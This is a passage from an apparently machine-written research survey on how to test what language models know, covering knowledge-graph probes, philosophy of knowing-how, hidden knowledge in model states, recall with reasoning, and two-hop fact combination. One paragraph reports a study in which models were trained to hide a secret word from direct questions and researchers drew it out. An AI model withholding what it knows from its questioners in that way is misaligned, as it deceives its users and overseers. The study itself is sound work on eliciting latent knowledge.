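A structured record can also hold a whole procedure. *Constructing Evaluation Datasets for Procedural Reasoning* (Elshabrawy, Dass and Goel, 2026) uses a format called Task-Method-Knowledge. A task has a goal and conditions for success and failure, a method has states and the transitions between them, and the knowledge part holds the concepts the method relies on. Unlike a plain chain of "precedes" links, such a record could include a loop for a stuck nut.

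So triples can store order and conditions, and the remaining limit on storage is coverage. Each qualified statement about boiling water covers one pressure, while the equation covers all of them. Even someone who knows only that water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops can still apply that to a pressure nobody has recorded.

### What existing probes ask

Wikidata can store a condition on a fact as a qualifier, but LAMA's templates have no slot for one, so LAMA doesn't test for the condition. A researcher could write longer templates, but would find fewer conditions in Wikidata than the number of qualifiers suggests. Falquet and Aljalbout found that about 20% of Wikidata's 1.6 billion statements had a qualifier in January 2025. Their figures imply that more than half of these qualified statements, about 180 million, record an author's position in a list of authors. Qualifiers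 that limit when, where or to what a statement applies make up less than 10% of all qualifier uses.

People also disagree about how much a statement should depend on its qualifiers. Wikidata Query Service Tutorial's *Statements with Qualifiers* advises that a statement should be useful without them. But its example, a query for the publication dates of nine Star Wars films, returns 32 results, presumably because the films opened on different dates in different places. Falquet and Aljalbout treat a boiling point as a pair of values, a temperature and a pressure, and point out that such properties generally make no sense without their qualifiers. A missing qualifier is also ambiguous. Wikidata gives the thickness of the Aletsch Glacier as 900 metres with no date, although glaciers grow and shrink.

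Extra nodes create a different problem for a probe. In Noy and Rector's version of Christine's diagnosis, the triple that starts with Christine ends in an unnamed node, and a second triple links that node to the tumour. A researcher can't ask a model to complete "Christine has diagnosis ___", because the missing object has no name. The sensible question is "What is Christine's diagnosis, and how certain is it?" Triples can store the answer, but it takes three of them, so the researcher can't form the question by hiding the object of one.

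Some short questions do include a condition. SimpleQA's question about the winner of the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award gives the year, and "At what temperature does water boil at 70 kPa?" gives the pressure. These questions test whether the model can use a condition it is given, but not whether it notices that an unstated condition matters, which is also part of conditional knowledge. A better test would describe a cook at a mountain hut whose potatoes are still hard after the usual cooking time and ask what went wrong.

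Researchers have begun to write questions about order and conditions. Elshabrawy and colleagues had a language model generate 690 questions and answers on 23 topics from a university AI course. One question asks which checks must succeed, and in what order, for a program to pick out the birds from a list of animals. When the model had to treat the structured record as its main source, 92.6% of the questions were supported by the record and understandable on their own. A language model made these judgements, and human experts did not fully check them, but the result suggests that structured procedures can yield usable questions in large numbers.

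Anuyah and colleagues test conditions more directly. They write up to five versions of each claim: the original, one with the condition removed, one with a different condition, one that contradicts the condition, and one that contradicts the relation. The model reads the source text and decides whether it supports each version. This can show when a model recognizes the two things and their relation but ignores the condition, which happened often. However, because the model is given the text, the test measures careful reading more than stored knowledge.

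### Knowing how and knowing that

Suppose a researcher adds every missing order, condition and exception to the test, and the model gets them all right. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all but still plays badly.

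Ryle answers the objection that the weak player learned the maxims by rote without really knowing them, and would play well if he thought about them seriously during the game. Ryle says that a weak player may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, and if he does, he may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. Giving him another maxim about when to use the earlier ones doesn't solve the problem, because he then has to apply that one too.

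Ryle makes the same point about reasoning, with a puzzle he takes from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and the teacher can go on adding statements forever. For Ryle, knowing a rule of inference means being able to draw the inference, and no fact can replace that ability.

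Knowledge bases face a practical version of this problem. Suppose one triple records that Ann worked at a firm and another that Bob did. They were colleagues only if their times there overlapped. Falquet and Aljalbout give a general form for such rules: from (s₁, p₁, v₁)[T₁] and (s₂, p₂, v₂)[T₂], conclude (s₃, p₃, v₃)[T₁ ∩ T₂], provided that T₁ and T₂ overlap. If Ann was there from 2001 to 2005 and Bob from 2004 to 2008, they were colleagues from 2004 to 2005. Even if the rule is stored as another statement, a program still has to compute the overlap and apply the rule. A language model has to use the same weights to store facts and to combine them, so a test of the facts alone doesn't test whether the model can combine them.

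Ryle's view implies that a tester should watch the model perform a task. A language model produces text both when it recites a rule and when it applies one, so the two are easy to confuse. A model that answers "before" when asked whether to loosen the wheel nuts before or after jacking up the car has recited the rule. A model applies the rule if it puts the steps in the right order for a driver who has mentioned only a flat tyre, or if it spots the mistake in someone else's instructions. Ryle also allows for skill without knowledge of the rules, as in a pupil who argues well but has never heard of formal logic. Likewise, a model might order the steps correctly every time and still answer a question about the rule incorrectly.

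### The reply that knowing how is knowing that

Ryle's view was standard among philosophers for decades. In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposing view, intellectualism, which holds that someone who knows how to ride a bike knows a proposition (Schwartz and Drayson, *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*). Their main argument came from grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and the second is true if Mary knows a true answer to the question "Where can I find one?". By analogy, Mary knows how to play the piano if there is a way of playing that she knows is a way for her to play.

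The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* tests this idea with the example of a learner at a swimming pool. An instructor points to a swimmer and tells the learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now knows a true proposition about a way to swim, but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the learner has to grasp the proposition in a practical way, which watching a swimmer doesn't provide. Critics find this notion obscure, and some suspect that it is just knowing how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the machine can already carry out. On her account, anyone who grasps a task in this practical way can perform it.

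Intellectualists also answer Ryle's claim that the rules would never run out. A driver who knows that the light is red can brake without first deciding to think about that fact. If using knowledge doesn't always require a separate, deliberate act, the chain of further rules never starts. Some of Ryle's defenders reply that people can use what they know intelligently or stupidly even when they don't use it deliberately, and that this starts the chain again, so the dispute remains open.

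Testers don't need to settle this debate. If intellectualists are right, knowing how to change a wheel is propositional knowledge, and triples with enough additions might record its content. But the learner at the pool shows that someone can give the right answer in words without the practical grasp that intellectualists require, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model has that grasp still needs to watch it do the task. Intellectualism supports fact probes more strongly when the task is answering questions, because a model that gives the right answer has then done the task.

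In the same debate, early intellectualists argued that people can know how to do something they are unable to do, and that a pianist who has lost her arms, for example, still knows how to play. Their opponents reply that she keeps a general ability and lacks only the means to use it. On either view, a model may fail a practical test because it lacked a tool, a file or enough time, so the tester has to rule these out before concluding that it lacks the knowledge.

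Success at a task can also be misleading evidence of knowing how to do it. The philosopher Katherine Hawley describes Susie, who tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand her unconscious tapping on the cigarette packet. Susie reliably annoys Joe but doesn't know how to annoy him. A model might likewise pass a practical test because of some accidental feature of the test, much as it might guess a birthplace from a name. The tester can check for this by changing the circumstances. If Susie's packet were soft enough to muffle the tapping, for example, her smoking would no longer annoy Joe.

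### Memory for facts and memory for skills

Psychologists similarly distinguish declarative from procedural memory. Declarative memory covers what a person can bring to mind as a statement or an image, according to a definition quoted in *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How*, while procedural memory covers motor, perceptual and cognitive skills. John Anderson made this distinction central to his 1983 theory of the mind, in which declarative memory holds facts and procedural memory holds rules that pair a condition with an action. For example, one rule might be to loosen the nuts if the goal is to remove a wheel and the car is still on the ground. Unlike a bare triple, this rule includes a goal and a condition, and it produces an action when both apply.

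Anderson also held that beginners work slowly from stated instructions, one step at a time, and that practice turns those instructions into rules they can follow without consulting them. This suggests testing a model on a task first without instructions and then with a full written list of facts and steps. If the model succeeds only with the list, it lacked some of those facts or steps, or at least failed to recall them. If it fails even with the list, it has trouble applying them. Anderson's theory is about people, though, and a language model may not store facts and skills separately. The theory gives researchers a reason to test the two separately, but it doesn't predict that the scores will differ.

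### Tacit knowledge in a language model

Tests of behaviour don't show how a model arrives at its answers. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) approaches this problem using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 definition of tacit knowledge. A conventional database has explicit knowledge, because it holds statements that a programmer can read. At the other extreme, a system may only conform to a rule. A network that tells cats from dogs conforms both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, and its correct answers don't show which rule it uses, if either. A system with tacit knowledge lies between the two, because it contains no readable rule but something inside it does what the rule describes.

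Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings.
- Inputs that belong together must produce their outputs through a shared internal cause. In a network that knows where the Eiffel Tower is, one mechanism should lie behind its answers to every wording of the question.
- Those inputs must also share some property that sets off the mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks with distributed representations fail the last condition, because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models give words with similar meanings similar representations, and she argues this is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

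Budding's main evidence comes from the editing experiments of Meng and colleagues, in which an edited fact usually carried over to reworded questions and left most answers about other subjects alone. If the model had memorized each question separately, the edit would have changed only that one answer. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to spread or affected unrelated answers, and the experiments used an early model. Later work also found that edits in other parts of a model worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't prove where the fact is stored.

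If Budding is right, some of a model's factual answers come from an internal structure that plays the role of knowledge, so critics can't dismiss them all as recitation. Her argument also implies that a fact probe alone can't identify those answers, because two models can give the same answers when one model's answers share a cause and the other's were memorized separately. A researcher has to intervene inside the models to tell them apart.

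The evidence she discusses concerns locations and other facts that fit easily into a triple. A comparable experiment on conditional knowledge would alter whatever inside the model links air pressure to boiling. If the model knows the condition tacitly, its advice on cooking potatoes at altitude and its explanation of how a pressure cooker works should change, while its answers about the freezing point of water should stay the same.

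## Does a failed probe show that a fact is absent?

The rock band Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A language model may name the club when asked where Oasis first played, yet fail to name the band when asked who played their first show at the Boardwalk. A tester who asked only the second question would conclude that the model had never learned the fact.

Some researchers therefore distinguish encoding (storing a fact in the model's weights) from recall (producing it when asked). To look for facts that a model stores but doesn't produce, they have read its internal states and tried prompts that resemble its training text.

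### Ranking answers instead of taking one

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, object to judging a model by a single answer. The answer can change with the wording of the question or the method of choosing tokens, and a model that accepts "NYC" may still reject "New York City". They measure whether the model scores right answers above wrong ones. For a question q, they pair each correct answer a with each plausible wrong answer b, and compute

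K = (number of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

where S is the score that an answer receives.

Suppose the question is about the capital of France. The correct answers are "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and the wrong ones are "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Nice", which makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the answers rank by score as Paris, Lyon, the city of Paris, Marseille, Nice, then "Paris" ranks above all three wrong answers and "the city of Paris" ranks above two. K is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A K of 1 counts as full knowledge.

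An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of a yes. Their internal score comes from a probing classifier, which estimates the chance that the answer is right from the model's hidden states as the model processes the question and answer. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than the best external score.

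One question put to Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
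| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

An ordinary fact probe would get the answer "BMW" and record a failure, while the classifier puts every pair in the right order. But the classifier gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, and it scores "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group". K depends only on the order, so a model can have full knowledge in this sense even when the classifier's scores leave considerable doubt.

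### Right answers that never appear

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on about 1,700 questions. The questions came from Wikidata triples with four relations that have clear, hard-to-guess answers: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label and a book's author. For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them. They added the recorded answer if it was not among the 1,000.

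The internal score beat every external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, by a relative 40% on average. If the best external score put half of the pairs in the right order, for example, a 40% gap would mean that the internal score put 70% of them in the right order. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking an answer than at producing one.

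For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the recorded answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never generated it. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 draws about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so most of these answers were probably less likely than that. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases in which no correct answer in any form had appeared and the recorded answer had a probability below 1%.

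Sampling more answers is therefore a poor way to find such facts. The models got 21.2% of the questions right when they picked the most likely token at each step, and 23.7% when the classifier chose among the 1,000 sampled answers. If the list had always included the recorded answer, the classifier would have chosen correctly 32.0% of the time.

### Does the classifier supply the knowledge?

The classifier needs training, and this opens the way to an objection. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, so it may have learned something about spouses and record labels that the language model did not contain. They took several precautions:

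- They removed training questions that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody was the subject of a question in one set and the answer to a question in the other.
- They used a linear classifier, which is too simple to work out much for itself.
- They trained it on right and wrong answers to the same question, and only on questions the model had answered correctly. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to detect whether the model knew the topic, without being able to tell one answer from another.

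The answers that the models never generated are also evidence here. In training, the right answers were all the model's own first choices, so a classifier that had only learned to recognize answers the model was likely to give would have ranked an answer the model never produces near the bottom. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. For marriages, the marking covered about 315,000 answers to some 1,400 questions, or more than 200 per question, so a random order would put a given answer first less than 1% of the time.

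A classifier could still beat chance if the fact is absent from the model, for example by preferring names from the right country. The comparison is also uneven because the classifier was trained and the external scores were not. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the text of the question and answer, without access to the model.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show why probes should be compared with predictors that use only the visible text. They had language models write out the conclusions of logical arguments, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. Predictions from ten features of the text, such as its length and format, were at least as good as predictions from the models' internal states.

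They then removed that clue by asking a model to judge ready-made conclusions with "yes" or "no". A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid. A classifier that read its internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with a score of 0.887. The model favoured "yes" more strongly for valid conclusions, but still favoured it for every invalid one. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without using its internal states. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

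A misplaced cut-off can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change their order. But a better external score might narrow the 40% gap on facts. Villuri and colleagues found that the outputs on these logic problems contained nearly everything the classifier found, though they did not test the recall of facts.

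Internal states might also reveal little more than how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. Classifiers that read a different model's states did about as well as those that read the model's own, seemingly because models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On the rest, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. So a model's states contain some information about what that model can recall, but less than the classifiers' overall success suggests. Comparing answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem because the question is equally hard for every answer compared.

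A classifier should also fail when the model has no relevant knowledge. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LUMOS* on the OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public. Their linear classifiers separated right from wrong answers with 71 to 83% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about material in that text. On questions about events after the models' release, accuracy was 51 to 64%, in several cases barely better than a coin toss. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers kept only later events on which all three models failed every time.

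They also looked at questions about people and things that the training text mentions only once. The model with 7 billion parameters chose the right option 54% of the time, while the classifier scored 84%. These figures are on different scales, since guessing among four options gives 25%, so the 30-point difference doesn't mean that 30% of facts were lost. The model with 32 billion parameters chose correctly 68% of the time and the classifier still scored 84%, which suggests that larger models make better use of what they encode. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, likewise trained one classifier to find the right option in a model's hidden states and another to find the option the model would choose. They found both signals in the hidden states, and the two diverged.

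### Prompts that resemble the training text

Outside researchers can't read the internal states of most frontier models, so in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues look for encoded facts with prompts alone. They take a passage from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training text, and cut it off just before the answer. If the model completes the passage correctly, they conclude that it encodes the fact, even if it fails on ordinary questions about that fact.

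Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten tasks each. Two of the tasks test encoding, four test knowledge, and four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions. The model attempts each task eight times and another language model marks the attempts. The grade is c/(c + i), where c is the number of correct attempts and i the number of incorrect ones, leaving out vague or evasive replies. A grade above 0.5 is a pass. The definitions are:

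- A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, without thinking.
- A model knows a fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. Two of these follow the order of the source text and two reverse it, with a formal and a casual wording for each direction.

One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The prompts in the table are shortened from WikiProfile, and the results are invented to show how the rules work.

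| Task | What the model must supply | Correct attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the passage | The name that follows "along with bassist" | 7 of 8 | Pass |
| Question after the passage | The bassist's name | 8 of 8 | Pass |
| Direct question | The bassist who formed Love and Money with the three others | 6 of 8 | Pass |
| Direct question, casual wording | The same name | 5 of 8 | Pass |
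| Reversed question | The band that Paterson formed with the three others | 3 of 8 | Fail |
| Reversed question, casual wording | The same band | 4 of 8 | Fail |

This model encodes the fact, which a pass in either of the first two rows would have been enough to show. It doesn't know the fact, because it failed both reversed questions and knowing requires passing both. Its narrowest failure was in the last row, where it scored 4/8 and needed more than 0.5.

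Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking and collected more than 4 million answers. The table shows five of the models. The last three columns count only facts that the model encodes.

| Model | Encodes | Knows without thinking | Knows only with thinking | Does not know even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
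| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Calderon and colleagues estimate that the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98% of the facts, though GPT-5.2 encodes slightly fewer. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. Size improved encoding more than recall. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, the share of facts the model did not encode fell from 85% to 23%, but the share it encoded and could not recall, even with thinking, rose from 13% to 32%.

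### Rare facts and reversed questions

Frontier language models appear to do badly on obscure facts mainly because they fail to recall facts they have encoded. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The gap was 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall, and the other frontier models showed the same pattern. Earlier researchers usually assumed that models did badly on obscure facts because they lacked the capacity to store them. That explanation may still hold for small models, since the encoding gap was much larger in Gemma 3 4B.

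The Oasis example at the start of this section is a case of the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues described how a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't get from B back to A. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models they tested have the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reversed ones for 74%, but this gap disappeared when the questions offered four options. In that format, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. If training stored only a one-way link, the reversed questions should have been harder in that format too.

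The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the wrong options are easy to rule out. In the reversed question about Bobby Paterson, one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question names as the other musicians' former band. A model can also pick the correct answer, Love and Money, because that name often occurs near Paterson's, without being able to state how the two are related. Recognizing the answer shows that the model associates the names, but not that it can recall the whole fact in both directions.

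### What thinking recovers

Models that can't recall a fact directly often can after writing out some reasoning. Models trained to reason this way recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts that they did not encode. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

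This is puzzling at first, because answering these questions takes one lookup, not several steps of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck. It might also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it find a fact it has stored. More variety would make right answers less consistent, but the models trained to think gave right answers more consistently, so variety can't be the main cause.

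Inference is harder to rule out. A model that knows Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played could infer the right answer without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues think recall is the simpler explanation, because thinking helped much more with encoded facts than with unencoded ones. They concede that inference would also produce some of this difference, because a model that lacks one fact about a band may well lack related facts too.

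In *Thinking to Recall*, some of the same researchers examined how thinking helps (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026). They ran two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, drew up to 100 answers to each question, and recorded how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this rate for every model and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. Thinking did not help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, but there were too few multi-step questions for a firm conclusion.

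The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so the extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless. However, performance fell once the filler went past about 2,000 tokens, and filler never matched real thinking. To test the effect of the thinking's content, they collected the related facts that the model had recalled while thinking and deleted any statement that gave away the answer. With thinking off and this short list in the prompt, the model regained most of the benefit. Recalling related facts seems to lead the model to the one it needs. But when the model produced false facts while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

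Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step helps less reliably. Calderon and colleagues found that it made most of the Gemma 3 models more likely to answer correctly at least once but less likely to do so consistently, as the luck explanation would predict. Ye and colleagues found that it hardly changed the accuracy of the OLMo 2 models. Even models trained to think may have room to improve at recalling facts, since most of that training uses mathematics and code. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that these models don't by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can improve this.

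### How much of the gap comes from the rules

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, and as knowing it if it passes all four of the others. These rules would create a gap between the facts encoded and the facts known even if all six tasks were equally hard. Suppose a model passes each task with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. It would encode 1 - 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, not far from the real figures for GPT-5. In practice, a model that passes one task about a fact is more likely to pass the rest, so the rules explain less of the gap than this calculation suggests, but they still explain part of it.

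GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but it passed all four questions, direct and reverse, for only about 65%. Roughly half of its failures therefore came from requiring it to answer in reverse as well. A user who only wants to know who played bass in Love and Money would count that fact as known if GPT-5 answered the direct questions correctly.

Calderon and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. Even when they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, frontier models encoded nearly all the facts, and thinking recovered more than 10% of them. Whether the wording was formal or casual made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. But those tests compared how often a model passed with each wording, so a model could fail on different facts with each and still show no overall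 difference.

The encoding test may have the opposite fault and be too easy. A strong model could guess the missing answer from the passage before it, which averages about 100 words. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that don't appear in the passage and that a reader could not easily guess. They also turned thinking off to limit inference. But they report no results for passages the models can't have read, which would measure guessing directly.

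Even without that check, Gemini 3 Pro would have to guess very well for its 98.1% pass rate to greatly overstate how many facts it stores. By the usual correction for guessing, it would store 96.2% of the facts if it could guess half of the others, and 81% if it could guess 90% of them. Gemma 3 1B passed only 14% with the same passages in front of it, so a weak guesser can't get most of the answers from the context. A stronger model will guess better, but a rate of 90% for names like Bobby Paterson is hard to believe.

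### What a wrong answer is worth as evidence

These figures give a rough estimate of the share of facts a model encodes among those it fails to recall directly. If a model encodes E percent of all the facts and knows D percent without thinking, this share is (E - D)/(100 - D). It is 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, 88% for GPT-5, 63% for Gemma 3 27B and 14% for Gemma 3 1B. A failed test is therefore good evidence that the smallest model lacks a fact, but very poor evidence that the largest ones do.

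A failure here means failing any of the four questions. If we count only the two direct questions, the share for GPT-5 is still at least about 78%. Both estimates apply to facts from Wikipedia, which developers have good reason to include in training. A frontier model may never have trained on a company's internal records or an unpublished lab method, so a wrong answer about those would be better evidence that it lacks the fact.

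A model may also fail a question because it was trained to withhold the answer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without stating it. None of the copies revealed its word when asked directly. A second language model that read the hints guessed the word at least once in ten tries for 95% of the copies. Asking about a word's meaning or origin can therefore bring out knowledge that a direct question misses. This possibility also matters for models that have been through unlearning.

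## Do single facts predict what a model can combine?

"Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" is a two-hop question, where a hop is one fact lookup in a chain. The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the linking entity. The question doesn't name him, but a model that works through the chain needs him for the second lookup.

A fact probe tests each lookup separately. Suppose a model gets each kind of fact right 90% of the time. If the two lookups succeed independently, it should answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of two-hop questions, which require both facts. If they aren't independent, it should answer between 80% and 90%. These estimates assume that a model with both facts can always combine them, which is far from true when it has to answer without reasoning first.

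*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small test of three models of one to two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. Each model got at least 19 of the first facts and all 20 of the second facts right, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. When the models failed, they typically gave the linking entity, for instance naming Denmark as the capital of Hamlet's country. Even these scores may overstate how well the models combine facts, because one chain runs from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, and a model can get from the tower to Paris without using the link to France.

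### Questions without shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to exclude questions like the one about the Eiffel Tower. They discuss a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The link is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could also give that answer because Johansson is American, or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a country. They used four filters:

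- They left out chains in which another well-known fact joins the first entity to the answer, which rules out the Johansson question.
- They searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text, and dropped a question if its first entity and its answer appeared in the same document.
- They asked each model the question again without the first entity ("the year the person was born"). If the model still got it right, they didn't count the question.
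- They didn't count correct answers in which the model wrote down the link first or listed several candidates.

This left 7,232 questions built from Wikidata facts. Yang and colleagues scored each model only on questions for which it knew both single facts, so a model that could always combine them would score 100%. GPT-4o scored 7.6% when it answered at once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4%, the two highest scores among the 41 models.

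Scores varied widely with the kind of link. GPT-4o combined 84.5% of the fact pairs when the link was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. About 96% of the questions have a year as the link, so the overall score mostly reflects those questions. Only 166 questions have a country as the link, which makes that figure less certain, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. They also found the link in the internal states of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, more often when the link was a country.

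Without the filters, models scored about three times as high on a similar set of questions. Yang and colleagues also checked an earlier two-hop test, Compositional Celebrities, and found that for 85% of its questions, the first entity and the answer appeared together in a public collection of training text.

For most models, nobody outside the company can be sure that two names never appeared together in the training text. OLMo 7B is an exception because its training text is public. At some point in training, it had learned both single facts for 110 suitable questions, and it answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point. In 12 of the 13 cases, it learned the single facts before the combined answer. So a small model can combine facts that never appeared together in its training text, but it rarely does.

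### Teaching a model invented facts

Researchers can also rule out shortcuts by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on the marriages and birthplaces of fictional people. A model might learn from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born.

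They created 693 such chains and wrote each question in 30 ways. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. The models learned these facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when allowed to reason step by step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models where this could be checked, the right answer was also no more probable than a random answer from another question, so there was no sign of partial success.

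An early version of the paper called this failure the "two-hop curse". A later version also reports an experiment in which only the first fact is invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala.

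Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model knew over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second ones, so it would get about 64% of the combined questions right if it looked up each fact independently. When it had to combine the two facts at once, it got roughly 20% right, which is less than a third of the prediction but well above chance. In the sets about countries of birth, a surname like Virtanen could hint at Finland, but it gives no clue about Scala.

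The models also succeeded when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence of combining, because a model trained on a document that contains both Russ and Showing can learn to link one directly to the other. Balesni and colleagues warn that success on real facts may come from memory, and that failure on invented ones may come from the artificial way in which the model learned them.

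### What newer models can do

By January 2026, the best models could answer many two-hop questions immediately, even when the two facts were barely related. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The test questions come from templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

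| Model, answering at once | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

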